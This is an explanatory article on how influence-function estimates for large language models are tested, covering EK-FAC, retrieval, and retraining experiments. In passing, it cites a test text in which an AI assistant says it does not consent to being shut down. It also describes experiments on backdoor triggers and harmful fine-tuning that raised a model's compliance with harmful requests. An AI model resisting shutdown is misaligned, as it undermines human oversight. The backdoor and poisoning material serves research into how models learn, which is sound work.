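Retraining a large language model once for every training example is infeasible, so researchers test influence estimates in other ways. Depending on the test, a good result may mean that the estimates predict how the model would change without certain examples, that they retrieve training examples with a known property, such as a grammatical construction, or that they retrieve examples that merely look relevant to a reader. By late 2026, there was good evidence that influence estimates often retrieve examples with a known property, though much better for some properties than for others. There was also evidence that they can identify large groups of sentences whose removal harms a model, but only weak evidence that they predict the size of the effect.

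### K-FAC and the check against the PBRF

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence estimates for four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models in earlier work had about 300 million. They approximated the inverse Hessian-vector product with EK-FAC, the corrected version of K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature).

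K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian of each layer separately. Let a be the inputs to a layer and d the gradient at its outputs, computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The layer's weight gradient consists of every entry of a times every entry of d. K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

average(aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ) ≈ average(aaᵀ) ⊗ average(ddᵀ) = A ⊗ S

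The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so inverting the two small matrices is enough. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block has about 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together have about 10 million.

K-FAC's approximation is exact if the inputs and the output gradients are independent. Suppose instead that a layer has one input and one output, and that a² and d² are both 2 on half the data and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is 2, but K-FAC gives 1 × 1 = 1. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one from the data, so it gives 2.

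Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF. Retraining would have taken too much computation, and they argue that the formula doesn't approximate its results. For the 810-million-parameter model, they used five test texts and approximated the PBRF with many steps of the Adam optimiser. EK-FAC agreed with it about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than plain gradient products. LiSSA has to run again for every test text, whereas EK-FAC fits the curvature once. The check shows that EK-FAC's approximations add little error, but not whether the estimates predict the results of retraining.

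For the larger models, the evidence was mostly the retrieved training texts. One test used an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. The top-ranked texts for the smallest model shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. The top text for the largest model was a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to abandon the ship's computer. The scene looks relevant, but no one knows whether a model trained without it would have answered differently. The search also covered only a fraction of the training data.

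### Retraining on subsets and taking one more step

Retraining is still practical when fine-tuning small models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 that reuses published losses from models retrained on 100 random halves of the data. Researchers can use these losses to compute a new method's linear datamodeling score without retraining any models.

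Li and colleagues used tail-patch scores to evaluate their LoRIF method on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In a tail-patch test, researchers train the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measure how much more likely the test text becomes. The test actually updates the model, but the change is very local. As in TracIn, the first-order effect of one plain gradient step involves no inverse Hessian, so a good tail-patch score is weak evidence of what training without the examples would have produced.

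### Finding examples of the same kind

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence estimates do poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven billion parameters each, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

One test mixed 20 harmful training examples with harmless ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. It compared plain gradient products, LiSSA, DataInf (a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian) and representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and uses no gradients. The table gives the percentage of correct top-ranked examples for Llama 2.

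| Harmful share of the data | Gradient products | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

In the last row, a random choice would have been right 8% of the time, so gradient products and LiSSA did far worse than chance. Perhaps a few harmless examples with large gradients came first in almost every ranking.

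The other tests had similar results. When Llama 2 had learned five different backdoor triggers, the gradient-based methods found a training example with the right trigger 26% to 43% of the time, and representation similarity always did. When the task was to match sentence transformations of the same type, the gradient-based methods succeeded 14% to 39% of the time and representation similarity 100%. Arithmetic was the only task on which all the methods did well.

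These tests assume that examples of the same kind are the influential ones. This is clearly right for the harmful examples as a group. Fine-tuning on them raised the rate at which Llama 2 complied with harmful requests from 0.24% to 91%, while fine-tuning on harmless examples raised it only to 0.48%. But if 19 harmful examples are enough to produce the behaviour, removing the twentieth changes little, and a low influence estimate for it could be correct. Representation similarity has an advantage in these tests because texts of the same kind tend to have similar activations, whether or not removing them would change the model's behaviour.

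Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected. On two of three datasets, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. This test shows which examples are enough to teach a task, but it doesn't measure how much worse a model would perform without them.

They propose three causes for the failures:

- **Damping.** They argue that if the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse is close to I/λ, so curvature drops out of the estimate. But low rank isn't enough for this, because the damped inverse still shrinks the few directions whose curvature is much larger than λ, as in Klochkov and Liu's example from OPT. Still, LiSSA and gradient products gave nearly identical results in most of the tests, so the curvature calculation was evidently contributing little.
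- **Convergence.** The accuracy of the estimates was low and unstable over the course of fine-tuning, while representation similarity did well throughout.
- **Parameter changes.** Harmful and harmless data moved the parameters of Llama 2 by the same distance, although only the harmful data changed its behaviour much. However, the influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient, so it takes account of direction as well as distance. Equal distances are compatible with very different estimates.

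The paper also justifies using the formula by calling the cross-entropy loss of language models strongly convex, but that loss isn't even convex in the parameters.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues checked the assumption that Li and colleagues had relied on, namely that the examples they hoped to retrieve were the ones that had taught the model. Their procedure had four steps:

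1. Choose a property and remove every training sentence that has it, as far as a filter can find them.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, with the same initial weights.
3. Test both models on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differ only in the property. Keep the pairs for which the full model prefers the correct sentence and the filtered model doesn't.
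4. Score each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences have the property.

In one study, researchers trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and compared three methods, using the library that Quirke and colleagues built. Gradient similarity ignores curvature. TrackStar estimates it from the compressed gradients of the training and test sentences, computed with the actual text as labels. K-FAC works as described above, but also uses compressed gradients. All three methods scale the gradients to length 1 so that a few large ones don't dominate. The resulting scores can rank sentences, but they can't predict how much the loss would change.

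The four grammatical properties were:

- *there* with a quantifier ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- question words that must stay with their noun ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
- negative polarity items, such as *anymore*, which need a negation or a similar context
- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself")

The table shows the results for 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property.

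| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Pairs kept | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There* with quantifier | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Question words | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 37.1 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

Filtering lowered accuracy to about chance or below for every property except *there* with a quantifier, so the models had mostly learned the other three from the sentences that the filter removed. The evidence for individual pairs is less certain because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once. For reflexives, the filtered model got 103 pairs right that the full model got wrong. If those reversals are due to random differences between the two training runs, a similar number of the 354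 pairs kept may be too.

The baseline was BM25, a search formula that scores a sentence by the words it shares with the test sentence and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on question words and did worse on the other two. The perfect score is not surprising, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in one reflexive pronoun and the filter had searched for such words. But it shows that influence estimates didn't score low on reflexives for lack of suitable sentences.

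Many of the retrieved sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could support the correct use of *himself*. For reflexives and negative polarity items, the ranking worked well only with the incorrect sentence as a contrast, and someone investigating an ordinary model output usually doesn't have such a sentence.

### Facts are harder to isolate

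For the factual tests, Sindlinger and colleagues used relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. The filter removed those sentences, along with sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, if that entity was not too common.

| Training data | Facts tested | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Facts kept | Highest share of relevant sentences in the top ten |
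|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 | 35% |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 | 26% |

Filtering had much less effect than in the grammatical tests, so the models could often answer without the removed sentences. There were also 158 Wikipedia facts that only the filtered model got right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that deleting a city such as Warsaw removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

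The shares in the last column are much higher than a random selection would give, since the removed sentences made up only about 1% of the data. They also partly understate the methods' success, because only sentences with both entities counted as relevant, although the filter had removed many sentences with just one. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 19% of the sentences contained both entities and 66% contained one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to scaling all gradients to the same length.

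### What retrieval can show about the formula

If the influence estimates reflect what the model learned, they should retrieve sentences with a given property more often for pairs the model learned from those sentences than for other pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues found this difference under nearly every definition of learning they tried, but it was small for reflexives and question words. Much of the retrieval in those two cases may be due to resemblance between sentences.

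The share of relevant sentences in the top ten is also weak evidence of how accurate the scores are. Sindlinger and colleagues compared their version of K-FAC with the 2023 version, which stores compressed test gradients instead of compressed training gradients. Across 16 test pairs per property, Spearman correlations between the two sets of scores were as low as 0.20. Yet the older version's share of relevant sentences was at most six percentage points below the best. When two sets of scores differ this much, at least one must predict retraining poorly, but the retrieval test barely distinguishes them.

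### Removing the sentences with the highest estimates

A more direct test is to remove the top-ranked sentences and train again. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical patterns, using models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They ranked the sentences with EK-FAC, set aside those that contained the pattern, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained from the same initial weights with the remaining data in the same order. They retrained 270 models in all.

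For every pattern and all five sets of initial weights, removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of 12. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on sentence pairs that they hadn't used for the ranking.

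This is the best evidence so far that influence estimates for a language model trained from scratch identify data that matter to retraining. For the five patterns that occurred in enough sentences for a direct comparison, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern did less harm than removing the 60,000 that the estimates had selected. In the retrieval tests, a retrieved sentence without the property is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

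But the individual estimates need not be very accurate to pass this test, since the selected group only has to contain more influential sentences than a random one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect. The damage was greatest for patterns that the models had barely learned, where small changes may be enough to reverse a preference. None of the comparison groups was selected by plain gradient products, so it is also unclear how much the inverse Hessian contributed.

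### The effect of a single passage

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single training example on GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. They trained 32 models from scratch, with eight random seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch with a text containing a short passage. Training was otherwise identical for models with the same seed.

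Fifty training steps after seeing a passage, models had a loss on it about 0.04 lower than models that had seen a different passage instead. This was true for all eight seeds and both passages tested. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of the original size for one passage, but the results for the other were too noisy to tell whether a difference that large remained.

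The parameters behaved quite differently. By the end of training, a model trained with an inserted passage was 44% as far from its unaltered twin as two models with different seeds were from each other. The distance was almost the same whether the passage was fluent prose or random characters. The influence formula predicts a much smaller change that depends on the example. However, the loss rose only slightly along the straight line between the twins, so most of the movement made little difference to the models' predictions.

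Speck and Shepard didn't compute influence estimates, and a passage seen later in training might have a more lasting effect. But if the lasting effect of one passage is usually this small, leave-one-out retraining can't provide a usable ground truth for pretraining, even for someone who could afford it. Removing thousands of examples at once, as Dai and colleagues did, at least produces an effect large enough to compare with the estimates.
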